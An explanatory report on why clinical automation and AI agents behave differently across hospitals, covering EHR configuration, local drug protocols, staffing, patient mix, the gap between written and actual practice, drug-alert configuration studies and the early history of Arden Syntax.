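# Why clinical automation varies across hospitals and specialties, and whether AI agents can be moved between them unchanged

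## What does it mean for a clinical task to be automated, and for the automation to transfer?

Clinical automation means using software to do part of patient care or the paperwork around it. The task may be small, such as warning that two drugs interact, or it may take many steps, such as reading a patient's history, working out which tests are missing, and ordering them. Hospitals have automated small tasks for decades, and since about 2024 language models have made it feasible to automate longer ones. Whether a system that works in one hospital will work in another depends partly on the software and partly on how similar the two hospitals' work is, and hospitals often use the same name for different work.

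### The software a hospital runs on

Nearly all of this happens in or around the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital keeps patient records and places orders. An order is a formal instruction to give a drug, run a blood test or take a scan. Each hospital configures its own copy of the EHR, so two hospitals with the same product can have quite different screens, alerts and defaults. Epic is the largest US seller, with 43.7% of the acute-care market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

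Some of that configuration matters a great deal for automation. An order set is a hospital's prepared bundle of orders for a given condition. A doctor who suspects pneumonia opens the pneumonia set and finds the chest X-ray, the blood cultures and the usual antibiotic on one screen, ready to sign. The formulary is the list of drugs that the hospital stocks and allows, so an order set copied from another hospital may name an antibiotic that the local pharmacy does not carry. Both are usually based on a local protocol, the hospital's own written rule for carrying out a task.

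Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or advice while they work. Outside programs can exchange data with the EHR through an application programming interface (API), often in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records.

### From rules to models to agents

MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised doctors on which antibiotic to give. Its makers wrote its medical knowledge by hand as rules, and doctors could ask it to explain its advice. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes such reasoning as transparent but brittle, because people had to encode and maintain every piece of knowledge. Hospitals still use hand-written rules for EHR alerts, some written in shared rule languages such as Arden Syntax.

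A prediction model learns from past records instead. To predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, developers train a model on thousands of old admissions, some of which ended in sepsis. The training finds the patterns of vital signs and laboratory results that tended to come before it. In use, the model turns each current patient's record into a risk score, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a set threshold. A nurse or doctor then has to take over.

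An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, reading records and acting through software tools. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test for such agents, fairly represents the work developers have in mind. Its cases come from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists in 21 specialties. The agent has to find the relevant information in an electronic health record, reason over it, place orders, prescribe drugs and document the plan, and the scoring includes whether those actions changed the record correctly. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* explains that a hand-written rule applies fixed logic to structured data, while an agent can also work from free text and handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that agents in general have more places to go wrong, so evaluators have to judge the whole sequence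 of actions and not only the final answer.

Fan and colleagues note that the older kinds of automation, rule-based checks and single-task models, keep reappearing as components of agents. An agent that handles suspected sepsis might call a prediction model for the risk score and then draft an order, which a dosing rule written years earlier might check. Whatever makes rules and models behave differently from one hospital to the next will also affect the agents that use them.

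### What hospitals use agents for in late 2026

Nobody has a good count of how many hospitals use AI agents. The best national figures on hospital AI use come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals surveyed between April and October 2025. About 81% used AI of some kind, 69% used prediction models, and 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common uses were ambient documentation, in which software listens to a visit and drafts the note (73%), and predicting how inpatients will fare (70%). The questionnaire had no question about agents. The American Hospital Association (2026), which runs the survey, has since added one, with a scheduling agent as its example, but the results don't seem to be out yet.

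Other surveys suggest that agents were rare until recently. Only 17 of more than 3,000 respondents mentioned them to KLAS, a firm that surveys buyers of health software, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness*, published in January 2026, summarises a survey of US health system executives in which 43% were piloting or testing agents and 3% had agents in live workflows. Microsoft sells AI to hospitals and took part in the study, so it had an incentive to report a higher figure, which makes the 3% more believable. Both surveys are about a year old, and the true figure is probably higher now.

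Vendors report much larger numbers, but they count different things. Epic told customers in 2026 that more than 85% of them use "Epic AI" and that over 300 organisations use its record summaries, Fierce Healthcare reported. The 85% figure is plausible, since Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with Epic's EHR were about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than hospitals with other systems. But a customer can be included in that figure by using any one of Epic's roughly 120 AI features, many of which draft or summarise text. Only early adopters have Agent Factory, Epic's tool for building agents, and other customers will get it in 2027.

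Epic says that an agent at ECU Health, a regional system in North Carolina, saves an estimated 20 hours a week by summarising requests to transfer patients. ECU gives the same figure in HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) and adds that it has seen no fabricated content. The two accounts may well share one estimate, which equals about half of one full-time job, and neither explains how anyone measured it. Only ECU mentions that staff found the summaries from a second agent, for discharge planning, too long, and that it had to change the agent's instructions right after launch. Both ECU agents write summaries for a nurse or case manager to read, although HLTH calls them autonomous. At Advocate Health, another early user, one agent writes summaries for pharmacists who verify drug orders, while others automate parts of infusion scheduling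 and messages to patients.

The fullest account comes from Duke University's health system, which built its own tool, Scout. A clinician types a question about one patient, and Scout searches the record in several steps and answers with a citation for every claim. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. The logs also contain details that a national survey would reduce to "in use". When Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026, 1,768 people started using it within 29 days. Among earlier users whom the team could follow for six months, 46% were active in the sixth. The most active fifth of users ran 59% of all tasks.

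None of these hospitals describes an agent that orders drugs without a clinician, though automation is moving in that direction. Utah had begun a pilot of AI-supported prescribing by mid-January 2026 (Handler, 2026, *Clinical AI Has Boomed*). In October, Epic enabled its agents to perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). That same week, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) described the company's interest in using agents for ordinary appointments. For now, the typical hospital agent reads, summarises or schedules, and a person acts on the result.

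### One name, two tasks

"Start an antibiotic for suspected sepsis" is a nominal task, meaning a task described only by its name, without the local details that determine what must be done. To automate it, someone has to specify five details: what triggers the task, what data are available, which actions the software may take, who approves them, and what counts as success. Two hospitals could differ on all five.

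| Part of the task | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk score, recalculated every 15 minutes, passes a threshold | A triage nurse ticks a box on a screening form |
| Data available | Monitors send vital signs to the EHR continuously | Nurses type in vital signs every four hours |
| Permitted actions | Software may draft orders from the sepsis order set | Software may only send a message |
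| Approver | The emergency doctor on duty | The doctor, plus a pharmacist for certain antibiotics |
| Standard for success | First dose within an hour of the alert | The right drug, with few unnecessary courses |

An agent built for Hospital A would not run at Hospital B, because nothing there produces the score that triggers it. If B's engineers connected it to the nurse's form instead, it would read vital signs that may be four hours old, and it would not have permission to draft orders. Even if both problems were fixed, B's pharmacists might still judge the agent a failure because of the speed that A's managers valued.

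Research on agents tends to leave some of these parts out. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025 and found that about 92% had no event-triggered activation, meaning the agent did not start by itself when something happened to a patient. A hospital that wants to use such an agent to watch for sepsis has to add the trigger, and the original study will contain no evidence of how well that trigger works.

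The parts can also change within one hospital. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's entire history with a two-year window, so the task kept its name but had less data available. The reason was presumably cost, since the median task cost $1.51 with the unlimited window and $0.13 with a 30-day one.

### Measuring a tool on 1,000 patients

Suppose a sepsis model runs on 1,000 invented patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

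| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. PPV matters most to the nurse who answers the alerts, and in this example about seven in ten alerts are false.

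All these figures depend on the alert threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the model might catch 45 of the 50 cases and wrongly flag 190 other patients. Sensitivity would rise to 90%, specificity would fall to 80%, and PPV would drop to 19%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 50 patients with sepsis and the 950 without form 47,500 possible pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the model ranks 42,750 of them correctly. The AUROC is a convenient summary of skill because it does not depend on any one threshold, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how many alerts its staff will get.

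### What "it transfers" can mean

Transfer means using a system at a site or in a specialty other than the one where its makers built or tested it. People who say a system transfers may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the model, given comparable information, ranks patients or answers questions with the same skill as before. Developers can check this on stored records without affecting anyone's care.

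A stronger claim is that the whole system behaves the same way, raising alerts about as often and as accurately, drafting similar orders and getting similar responses from staff. Equal skill does not guarantee this. Suppose a hospital where 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis uses the invented model at its original threshold, and sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%. For every 1,000 patients, the model would flag 16 true cases and 98 false ones. Its PPV would fall from 30% to 14%, even though the model itself is no worse. About six alerts in seven would be false, and staff may well begin to ignore them.

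Patients care about whether the tool brings equal benefit at each hospital, which depends heavily on what would have happened without it. Suppose doctors at the first hospital were already treating 10 of the 40 patients whom the model correctly flagged. The alert could help the other 30. At a hospital with the same patients and more watchful staff, doctors might already be treating 35 of the 40, so the same alerts, with the same PPV, could help only five. A somewhat weaker model may do more good at a hospital where nobody was looking for these patients.

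Duke's work on Scout is better documented than most, and it shows what the evidence usually covers. In a randomised trial across seven specialties, Scout cut the time needed for tasks by 37.6%, and its answers were no less accurate than the comparison by a margin fixed in advance. This is good evidence that Scout can perform these tasks across specialties within one health system. The usage logs record who opened the tool, how often, and for what. Yeh and colleagues left patient outcomes out of their study, and a study of one health system cannot show how Scout would perform in another.

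Most other agents have less evidence behind them. Handler cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies in which only 5% used real patient data. In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) graded 29 agents on a scale that roughly follows the same three claims. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine had early evidence, such as simulations, benchmark scores or observations from the vendor. None had a prospective study of its effect on clinical work or a trial showing that patients did better.

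## Why do hospitals carry out the same task differently?

Real hospitals differ about as much as the invented hospitals A and B in the sepsis example, even on tasks that sound routine. The differences come from their procedures, their staff, equipment and money, and their patients. Procedures are the easiest of these to study because a researcher can compare how different hospitals give the same drug.

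### Local procedures

Low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so intensive care units measure potassium often and supplement it when it falls. *Supplementation of calcium, magnesium, phosphate, and potassium in critically ill patients* (Yarnell, Bodley and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 47,988 intensive care patients in 52 US hospitals. For each of the four substances, the hospitals that supplemented most did so at least three times as often as those that supplemented least. Nearly all the hospitals gave potassium to at least half of their patients at some potassium level, but the highest such level ranged from 3.3 to 3.9 mmol/L. A patient at 3.6 mmol/L would probably get potassium in some of these hospitals and probably not in others.

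Magnesium use varied most across hospitals. For patients with the same blood magnesium level at different hospitals, the odds of getting magnesium were typically about twice as high at the hospital that used more of it. Doubling the odds would, for instance, raise a one-in-three chance to one in two.

Hospitals' written protocols for insulin differ widely. *Intensive insulin therapy in critical care* (2007) applied 12 hospital protocols to one sample patient with high blood sugar, and the recommended dose ranged from 27 to 115 units, a fourfold difference in a drug that can kill in overdose. Differences were still present in a more recent survey, *Variability in Intravenous Insulin Infusion Management in Italian Intensive Care Units* (Pujia, Neri and colleagues, 2026). Of the 128 nurses and nurse coordinators surveyed, 93% said their unit had a standard insulin protocol. Half reported starting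 insulin at a blood sugar of 180 mg/dL, about a third waited until 200, and the rest started at 160 or below. About 30% aimed for 90–140 and 17% for 140–200, so a reading of 150 would be too high in one unit and acceptable in another. These percentages are shares of nurses, not hospitals, because some respondents may work in the same unit.

Heart surgeons use heparin to stop blood from clotting in the heart-lung machine, and afterwards they reverse it with protamine. *Contemporary Clinical Practices in Anticoagulation Management During Cardiopulmonary Bypass* (Pereira, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 114 centres in 29 European countries. The usual starting dose was 300 units per kilogram at 61% of centres and 400 at 22%. For an 80-kilogram patient, that is the difference between 24,000 and 32,000 units. Before starting the machine, 41% of centres aimed for a clotting time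 of 400 seconds and 39% aimed for 480.

Centres in the same survey also differed in their escalation rules, meaning what staff do when the usual dose does not work. If a patient seemed resistant to heparin, 53% of centres first gave antithrombin, a protein that heparin needs in order to work, while 27% first gave more heparin. Software that drafts antithrombin as the next order would match practice in about half of these centres and conflict with it in about a quarter.

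Laboratory cut-offs differ too. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. *Diabetes management during cardiac surgery in the UK* surveyed 62 surgeons from all 33 UK heart surgery centres, and 19% had an HbA1c level above which they would not operate. The same result could therefore lead one surgeon to postpone an operation that another would carry out. Only 44% of the surgeons measured HbA1c routinely before surgery, so an agent would have no result to check against a cut-off for many patients.

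### Staff, equipment and money

Some differences come mainly from what equipment hospitals have and where they keep it, rather than from beliefs about medicine. In Pereira's survey, about 90% of centres had a machine for detailed clotting tests, but 50% kept it in the operating room and 40% in another department. A protocol that calls for a result within minutes is easier to follow with the machine in the room. In *Perprocedural Heparinization in Non-cardiac Arterial Procedures*, a survey of Dutch hospitals, three hospitals wanted to measure heparin's effect during artery operations but had no device to do so.

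Staffing changes by the hour, which changes how staff carry out the task. *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* (Luijcks, Visser and colleagues, 2025) compared how two Dutch university hospitals manage blood thinners around surgery. In one, staff had to deal with questions about new patients in the evening and proposed an extra handover earlier in the day. In the other, some patients still needed preoperative screening on the day they were admitted, and staff were unsure whether the surgeon or the anaesthetist was responsible for blood thinners. Both hospitals had wrong information about which blood thinners patients took. One group suggested hiring a case manager and the other suggested decision support in the EHR, but neither hospital had the resources.

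The Italian insulin survey found a larger difference. Guidelines suggest measuring blood sugar at least hourly until it is stable, but 58% of respondents in units run by local healthcare organisations said they measured it every four hours, compared with 14% in hospital trusts. A shortage of nurses is an obvious possible explanation, but Pujia and colleagues did not measure staffing. An insulin-dosing agent designed for hourly readings would lack a current one most of the time in many of these local units.

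Laws and insurers' rules also affect how hospitals carry out a task. California requires at least one nurse for every two intensive care patients, and most US states have no such rule, so a task that needs a second nurse at the bedside is easier to carry out in some states than in others. An insurer may require approval before it pays for a drug or scan, so ordering a scan takes an extra step for some patients in a ward but not others.

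### Patients

Hospitals with the same protocol and staffing may still have different patients. The mix of illnesses, or case mix, can also change quickly within one unit. Bhalla, Mizori and colleagues (2026), in *Restrictive Potassium Supplementation Strategy in a General Intensive Care Unit*, audited one London unit for a week in May 2025 and a week in September. Patients had atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, at 63 of 207 potassium doses in May and 3 of 202 in September. The audit covered only 48 patients, some of whom had many doses, so a few people probably account for most of the change. Small units will see such changes regularly, and any tool whose workload depends on heart rhythm will have much more to do in some months than in others.

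Drug resistance is the clearest example of how the correct action can depend on the patient population. Bacteria that an antibiotic reliably kills in one city may often survive it in another, so hospital laboratories publish tables of local resistance.

Patients' language, insurance and age also affect tasks. A screening tool that relies on patients describing their own symptoms works less well when the patient and nurse share no language and no interpreter is available. A discharge plan that depends on a new drug fails if the patient's insurance does not cover the drug. Staff in Luijcks's study pointed out that elderly patients often do not know which blood thinner they take, which limits what a phone call before surgery can achieve.

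### One patient in three hospitals

An example shows how these differences combine. The patient and all the numbers are invented, and the medicine is simplified.

A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department on a Friday evening with fever, pain in her side and burning when she urinates. The doctor suspects a kidney infection. She is stable, has healthy kidneys and no allergies, and has not taken antibiotics recently. The doctor orders a urine culture, in which the laboratory grows the bacteria and tests which drugs kill them, but has to start treatment before the result arrives.

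Of the three candidate drugs, ceftriaxone is the usual choice. Gentamicin comes second because it can harm the kidneys and needs monitoring. Ertapenem works against almost everything, but hospitals hold it in reserve to slow the spread of resistance.

| Invented figures | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria resistant to ceftriaxone | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Bacteria resistant to gentamicin | 3% | 5% | 3% |
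| Bacteria resistant to ertapenem | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Formulary | All three drugs | All three drugs | No gentamicin |
| Wait for a culture sent on Friday evening | 2 days | 2 days | 5 days (laboratory closed at weekends) |

Suppose all three hospitals follow the same rule. The doctor goes down the list and picks the first drug in stock for which the expected time on an ineffective treatment is at most 0.2 days. That expected time is the share of bacteria resistant to the drug multiplied by the wait for the culture result, assuming nobody switches the drug sooner.

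At Hospital A, ceftriaxone gives 0.06 × 2 = 0.12 days, so the patient gets ceftriaxone. At Hospital B, it gives 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 days, which is too long, so she gets gentamicin, which gives 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 days. Hospital C has the same resistance as A, but the closed laboratory raises the figure for ceftriaxone to 0.06 × 5 = 0.30 days, which is also too long. Gentamicin would be acceptable at 0.15 days, but the pharmacy does not stock it, so she gets ertapenem, which gives 0.05 days.

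The same reasoning about the same patient leads to a different drug in each hospital. An agent that had learned to give ceftriaxone at A and then moved to B would start 180 of every 1,000 such patients on a drug that does not work for them, whereas gentamicin would fail in only 50. Moving C's practice to A would instead overuse the reserve drug, giving it to all 1,000 patients to spare 50 of them an ineffective first treatment. If the woman had come to Hospital C on a Monday morning, with the laboratory open and a two-day wait, the right drug there would have been ceftriaxone.

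The limit of 0.2 days is itself a choice. With a limit of 0.4 days, all three hospitals would give ceftriaxone. A committee that worries more about resistance will set the limit higher than one that worries more about the patient being treated, and no laboratory result can show which is right.

### Wennberg and unwarranted variation

The American physician John Wennberg (1934–2024) did more than anyone to make such differences a subject of research. In 1967 he began using data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to study how well hospitals and doctors served their communities. He found large differences everywhere, although most people had expected him to find too little care in rural areas far from teaching hospitals. Care differed greatly even between Boston and New Haven, whose residents had some of the best academic hospitals in the world. Medical science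 was the same in both cities, so it could not fully explain the difference. Wennberg concluded that the supply of care mattered more than anyone had realised, because doctors find more reasons to use beds and specialists where there are more of them.

He called a difference unwarranted if illness, medical need, the evidence and patients' preferences could not explain it. The idea covers several failings. Some patients miss a treatment that clearly works. Others have an operation, such as surgery for back pain, because their surgeon favours it and not because they would have chosen it. Others go into hospital mainly because a bed is available.

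The differences can be large. The first atlas of variation from England's National Health Service, in 2010, reported a sixfold difference between areas in hip replacements per 1,000 people in need. In the US, one analysis found that Medicare spent almost 2.5 times as much per person in Miami as in Minneapolis after adjusting for age, sex and race. Wennberg and his colleagues argued that Medicare could cut its spending by at least 30% and improve care for the sickest patients. That estimate depends on the adjustment, and age, sex and race leave out a lot about how ill someone is.

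In principle, researchers can tell good variation from bad by adjusting for how ill patients were and what they wanted, then checking whether the remaining difference affects how patients fare. Yarnell and colleagues could do neither for potassium because their records lacked the necessary detail. They found that differences between hospitals accounted for only about 2% of the variation in patients' potassium levels, so it is unlikely that some hospitals gave more potassium just because their patients' levels were lower. But differences in patients' kidney function or heart disease might still explain part of the variation in how much hospitals gave.

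A randomised trial can show whether a difference in practice is justified. In the TIGHT K trial, O'Brien (2024) compared giving potassium to patients after heart bypass surgery whenever their level fell below 4.5 mmol/L with giving it only when the level fell below 3.6. The lower threshold was no worse at preventing atrial fibrillation and cost about $112 less per patient. This makes it hard for a heart surgery unit to justify still using 4.5 for typical bypass patients.

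The answer is less clear for other patients. The London unit that Bhalla and colleagues audited adopted the 3.6 threshold for general intensive care in July 2025, but only one of the 26 patients in the later audit week would have met TIGHT K's entry criteria. The unit's doctors could also aim higher for patients at risk of dangerous rhythms from the heart's lower chambers, based on evidence from a different trial. The change seems reasonable, but TIGHT K alone is not enough to justify it, and a strict 3.6 threshold would probably be wrong for some patients.

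The variation in protamine dosing looks plainly unwarranted. European guidelines recommend giving less protamine than heparin, but 57% of the centres in Pereira's survey still gave equal amounts of the two. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to poor uptake of the guidelines rather than doubt about the evidence.

Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) are less suspicious of variation than Wennberg. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, they argue that everyday clinical work "is—and must be—variable and flexible". In their view, care usually goes well because staff adjust to the conditions they find, so a manager who prevents these adjustments may make patients less safe. But they and Wennberg mean largely different kinds of variation. Wennberg compared average rates between places, while Hollnagel and colleagues mostly discuss how one team adapts from hour to hour.

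A doctor's judgement can conflict with Wennberg's definition when a hospital adjusts to scarcity. The hypothetical Hospital C gives a reserve antibiotic because its laboratory closes at weekends. This is the right decision for the doctor on Friday evening, but it is unwarranted by Wennberg's definition because neither the patient's illness nor her wishes explain it. The remedy by that definition is to pay for a weekend technician. Both judgements are correct, but whoever installs an agent at Hospital C has to go by the doctor's, because the agent cannot open the laboratory at weekends.

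### What the protocol describes and what staff do

A hospital's written procedure can differ from what its staff do. Safety researchers call the task as procedure writers picture it "work as imagined", and the task as staff carry it out "work as done". *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) explains that the gap between the two can make a guideline difficult or impossible to follow.

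van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026), in *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis*, measured the gap on nine wards in eight Dutch hospitals. The task was medication reconciliation at discharge, which means making an accurate list of a patient's drugs and sorting out any discrepancies before the patient goes home. The researchers first drew a chart of the task from national guidelines and each hospital's protocol, showing every step and what it depended on. Then they interviewed 63 nurses, doctors and pharmacy technicians and drew a second chart of what these people said they did.

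The second charts had more steps and more people, and the steps did not follow a simple sequence. On one ward, staff handled weekend discharges in varying ways. On three wards, nurses did not always feel able to explain the drugs to patients, and they asked the pharmacy for help at short notice when a discharge was complicated. One ward's protocol was out of date, so staff passed on the current arrangements by word of mouth. When time was short, staff relied on experience to choose between being thorough and being quick. The interviews took place between May 2020 and February 2021, during the pandemic, so staff may have improvised more than usual. Still, eight of the nine wards saw enough of a problem to propose or make changes.

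Direct observation can reveal gaps that people forget or won't admit in interviews. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital. Policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the observed doses, and for 92.5% of these the first nurse shared information that could sway the second. Compliance was excellent on paper, but only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check. The required checks had no significant association with fewer errors, and each took more than six minutes.

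Staff sometimes depart from a protocol on purpose. After the London unit lowered its potassium threshold to 3.6, doctors and nurses started 38% of doses when the patient's potassium was at or above the new threshold, compared with 4% at or above the old one. Some of these patients presumably had a heart condition that justified a higher target, and in other cases staff may have kept to the old habit, but the audit could not separate the two. Missed targets are even harder to interpret. In *Insulin therapy and blood glucose management in critically ill patients*, a one-day study of 69 French intensive care units, 46% of blood sugar readings in patients on intravenous insulin were above the protocol's target. Late or cautious dosing may explain some of these high readings, but very ill patients can have high blood sugar even when staff follow every step.

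An agent built from the written protocol would therefore behave differently from one trained on patient records. One based on the London unit's guideline would apply 3.6 to everyone and miss the exceptions. An agent trained on the unit's records would learn the exceptions along with the old habit, and nothing in the records would distinguish the two. Neither source would be enough on the Dutch ward with the outdated protocol, so the developer would have to ask the nurses.

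## Why does the same software behave differently in two hospitals?

Hospitals with different protocols will want different things from their software. But even when hospitals buy the same product for the same purpose, it ends up behaving differently, and this happens with products much simpler than an AI agent. The best measurements of these differences come from the warnings that doctors see when they order drugs.

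### One drug database in 358 hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug, the EHR can check the order against the patient's allergies, diagnoses, age and other drugs, and warn of a danger. Most US hospitals buy the medical knowledge behind these warnings from an outside company, as a database that plugs into the EHR. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) studied one such database, Medi-Span.

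The researchers used a test from the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospital safety. A hospital enters 10 to 14 made-up patients, with their ages, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, into its live EHR. A licensed prescriber then enters a list of unsafe orders for these patients and records any warning that appears. The score is the share of unsafe orders that produced the right warning.

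Medi-Span scored 94% with every alert enabled, before it was connected to an EHR. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged 61.1% in 2017, 65.7% in 2018 and 68.8% in 2019. Individual hospitals' scores in 2018 ranged from 24.2% to 100%. The gap between the product's score and the hospitals' scores was widest for warnings that depend on the patient's age or diagnosis.

| Type of unsafe order | Medi-Span with every alert on | Average hospital, 2018 |
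|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 100% | 96.6% |
| Drug interacts with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Drug is dangerous with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Drug is risky at the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Drug goes into the body by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Any order that could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% |

In every row of the table, at least one hospital scored 0% and another scored 100%. Hospitals scored higher than Medi-Span only on wrong routes, where its editors had not planned for some unlikely errors. Many hospitals deal with these errors without an alert. For example, some have removed the spinal route from the ordering menu for the cancer drug vincristine, which must go into a vein and never into the spine.

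The brand of EHR made almost no difference to scores. Average scores for the four brands in the study ran from 62.6% to 65.9%, while scores among hospitals with the same brand spanned about 55 percentage points or more. After allowing for hospital size, ownership, location and a few other characteristics, brand explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. In an earlier national analysis that covered several drug databases, the figure was 9.9%, which is still small.

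Co and colleagues attribute the variation to how each hospital configured the product. This is the most likely explanation, but they did not record any hospital's settings, and their whole statistical model explained only 3.7% of the variation. Some of the rest may come from the test itself, because each hospital got slightly different questions and its own staff recorded the warnings. Two of the researchers also work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in attributing the variation to settings rather than to the product.

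The data are also at least seven years old, and scores were rising. But scores still varied widely between hospitals in 2024. In one health system, 17 hospitals with the same EHR and drug database scored between 69% and 93% on that year's test. In another, 16 hospitals scored between 26% and 89%. These results are preliminary, but differences in product, owner or year don't easily explain them.

### Why hospitals switch alerts off

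A hospital that scores 65% has not necessarily made a mistake. The score counts warnings about unsafe orders but does not penalize warnings about safe ones, so software that warned about every order would score 100%.

Suppose doctors at a hospital write 10,000 drug orders a week, 20 of them dangerous. With every alert on, the software flags 19 of the dangerous orders and 2,000 harmless ones, so about one warning in 106 is for a dangerous order. With only selected alerts on, it flags 13 dangerous orders and 200 harmless ones, or about one in 16. If doctors heed half of the real warnings when every alert is on and nine in ten when only selected alerts are on, the selected alerts prevent about 12 dangerous orders a week and the full set prevents 9 or 10.

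Hospitals choose which warnings appear through settings that the vendor supplies because customers insist on them. A hospital can set how severe a drug interaction must be, or how far a dose must exceed the recommended maximum, before a warning appears. It can turn off warnings about duplicate treatment for some classes of drug. For allergies, it can warn about the exact drug only, about the whole class, or about related classes too. Some hospitals also reclassify an interaction from severe to moderate so that it falls below the cut-off.

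An alert can also be turned on and still never appear. Medi-Span can warn about drugs that harm a fetus, but only if the record shows that the patient is pregnant, and most hospitals struggle to keep that entry accurate. Someone has to update the record, because changing the alert settings would not help.

Better scores probably mean safer care. Co and colleagues cite a study in which preventable harm from drugs was 43% lower for every 5% rise in the score. The effect can't be that large across the whole scale, since a hospital that went from 65% to 95% would then eliminate about 97% of such harm, but it is believable that harm falls as scores rise. A hospital that scores 26% has almost certainly switched off, or failed to connect, warnings that its doctors would want.

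### The same order on different screens

The steps for placing an order also differ between hospitals. In *A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records*, Ratwani, Savage and colleagues (2018) gave the same made-up cases to 12 to 15 emergency doctors at each of four US health systems. Two of the health systems used Epic and two used Cerner, the two largest EHR brands at the time. The doctors ordered scans, blood tests and drugs while the researchers recorded their keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens.

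For some tasks, the average time differed ninefold between sites and the number of clicks eightfold. A scan order took 25 seconds at one site and more than a minute at another, and the clicks ranged from 8 to 31, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Points to Need for Performance Standards for EHR Usability and Safety* (2018). Error rates ranged from 0% to 30% for ordering Tylenol, a common painkiller, and from 16.7% to 50% for ordering a course of steroids whose dose is lowered over several days. These percentages are imprecise because each site had so few doctors that a 30% error rate means about four people.

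The AMA's *62 clicks to order Tylenol?* reports that sites using the same vendor's product got very different results. The AMA, the main US doctors' association, paid for the study and campaigns for easier-to-use electronic health records. Both vendors in the study had tested their products with users, as federal certification requires. But a hospital and its vendor change the product a great deal during installation, so the version doctors use may be quite different from the one that was certified.

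*Variation in Electronic Health Record Workflow Patterns*, a follow-up at the same four sites, traced one of these differences to its cause. The researchers described a 37-year-old with severe back pain and weak, numb legs, and asked 55 doctors to order MRI scans of all three sections of the spine. The doctors also had to give the reason, possible spinal cord compression, so the radiologist would know the scan was urgent.

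One site had set up its EHR so that doctors could order all three scans together and enter the reason once, in two steps. At another site, doctors ordered the scans one by one but could enter the reason for all three together, in four steps. At the other two sites, the same job took six steps. The 12 doctors who used the two-step method took 30 seconds on average, and 67% of them placed the right order with the right reason. The others took 73 seconds on average, and only about a fifth got both right. The marking was strict, and ordering the right scans with "back pain" as the reason did not count as a full success. All 12 doctors worked at the same site, so better training there could explain part of the difference. Still, the shorter method leaves fewer chances to forget something, and whether doctors could use it depended on how their site had set up the EHR.

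Hospitals have to make these choices even if they start with the vendor's standard version of the EHR. *Practices Supporting Electronic Health Record Transitions* (Rinne, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 42 people, mostly doctors and other clinicians, at four US health systems that had recently changed EHR. One said that Epic sells a standard version, but the hospital still has to go through every setting and decide what appears in each drop-down list. Another said that colleagues had recreated an old way of working in the new EHR, which broke other functions that depended on the vendor's design.

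The options in a drop-down list can change what a doctor communicates in a clinical order. If a hospital's list of reasons for a spinal MRI has no entry for cord compression, a doctor in a hurry may choose "back pain", and the radiologist will see an ordinary request. A program that learned to select "cord compression" at another hospital would not have that option here.

### Arden Syntax and the curly braces

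Programmers have been trying to move clinical rules between hospitals since the 1980s. By then several hospitals had written alerts that worked well, but *The arden syntax for medical logic modules* (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993) reports that getting one to run elsewhere took almost as much effort as writing the original. In June 1989, researchers from the US and Europe met at the Arden Homestead conference centre to find a way to share rules. The meeting led to Arden Syntax, a common language for clinical rules, which became a published standard in 1992.

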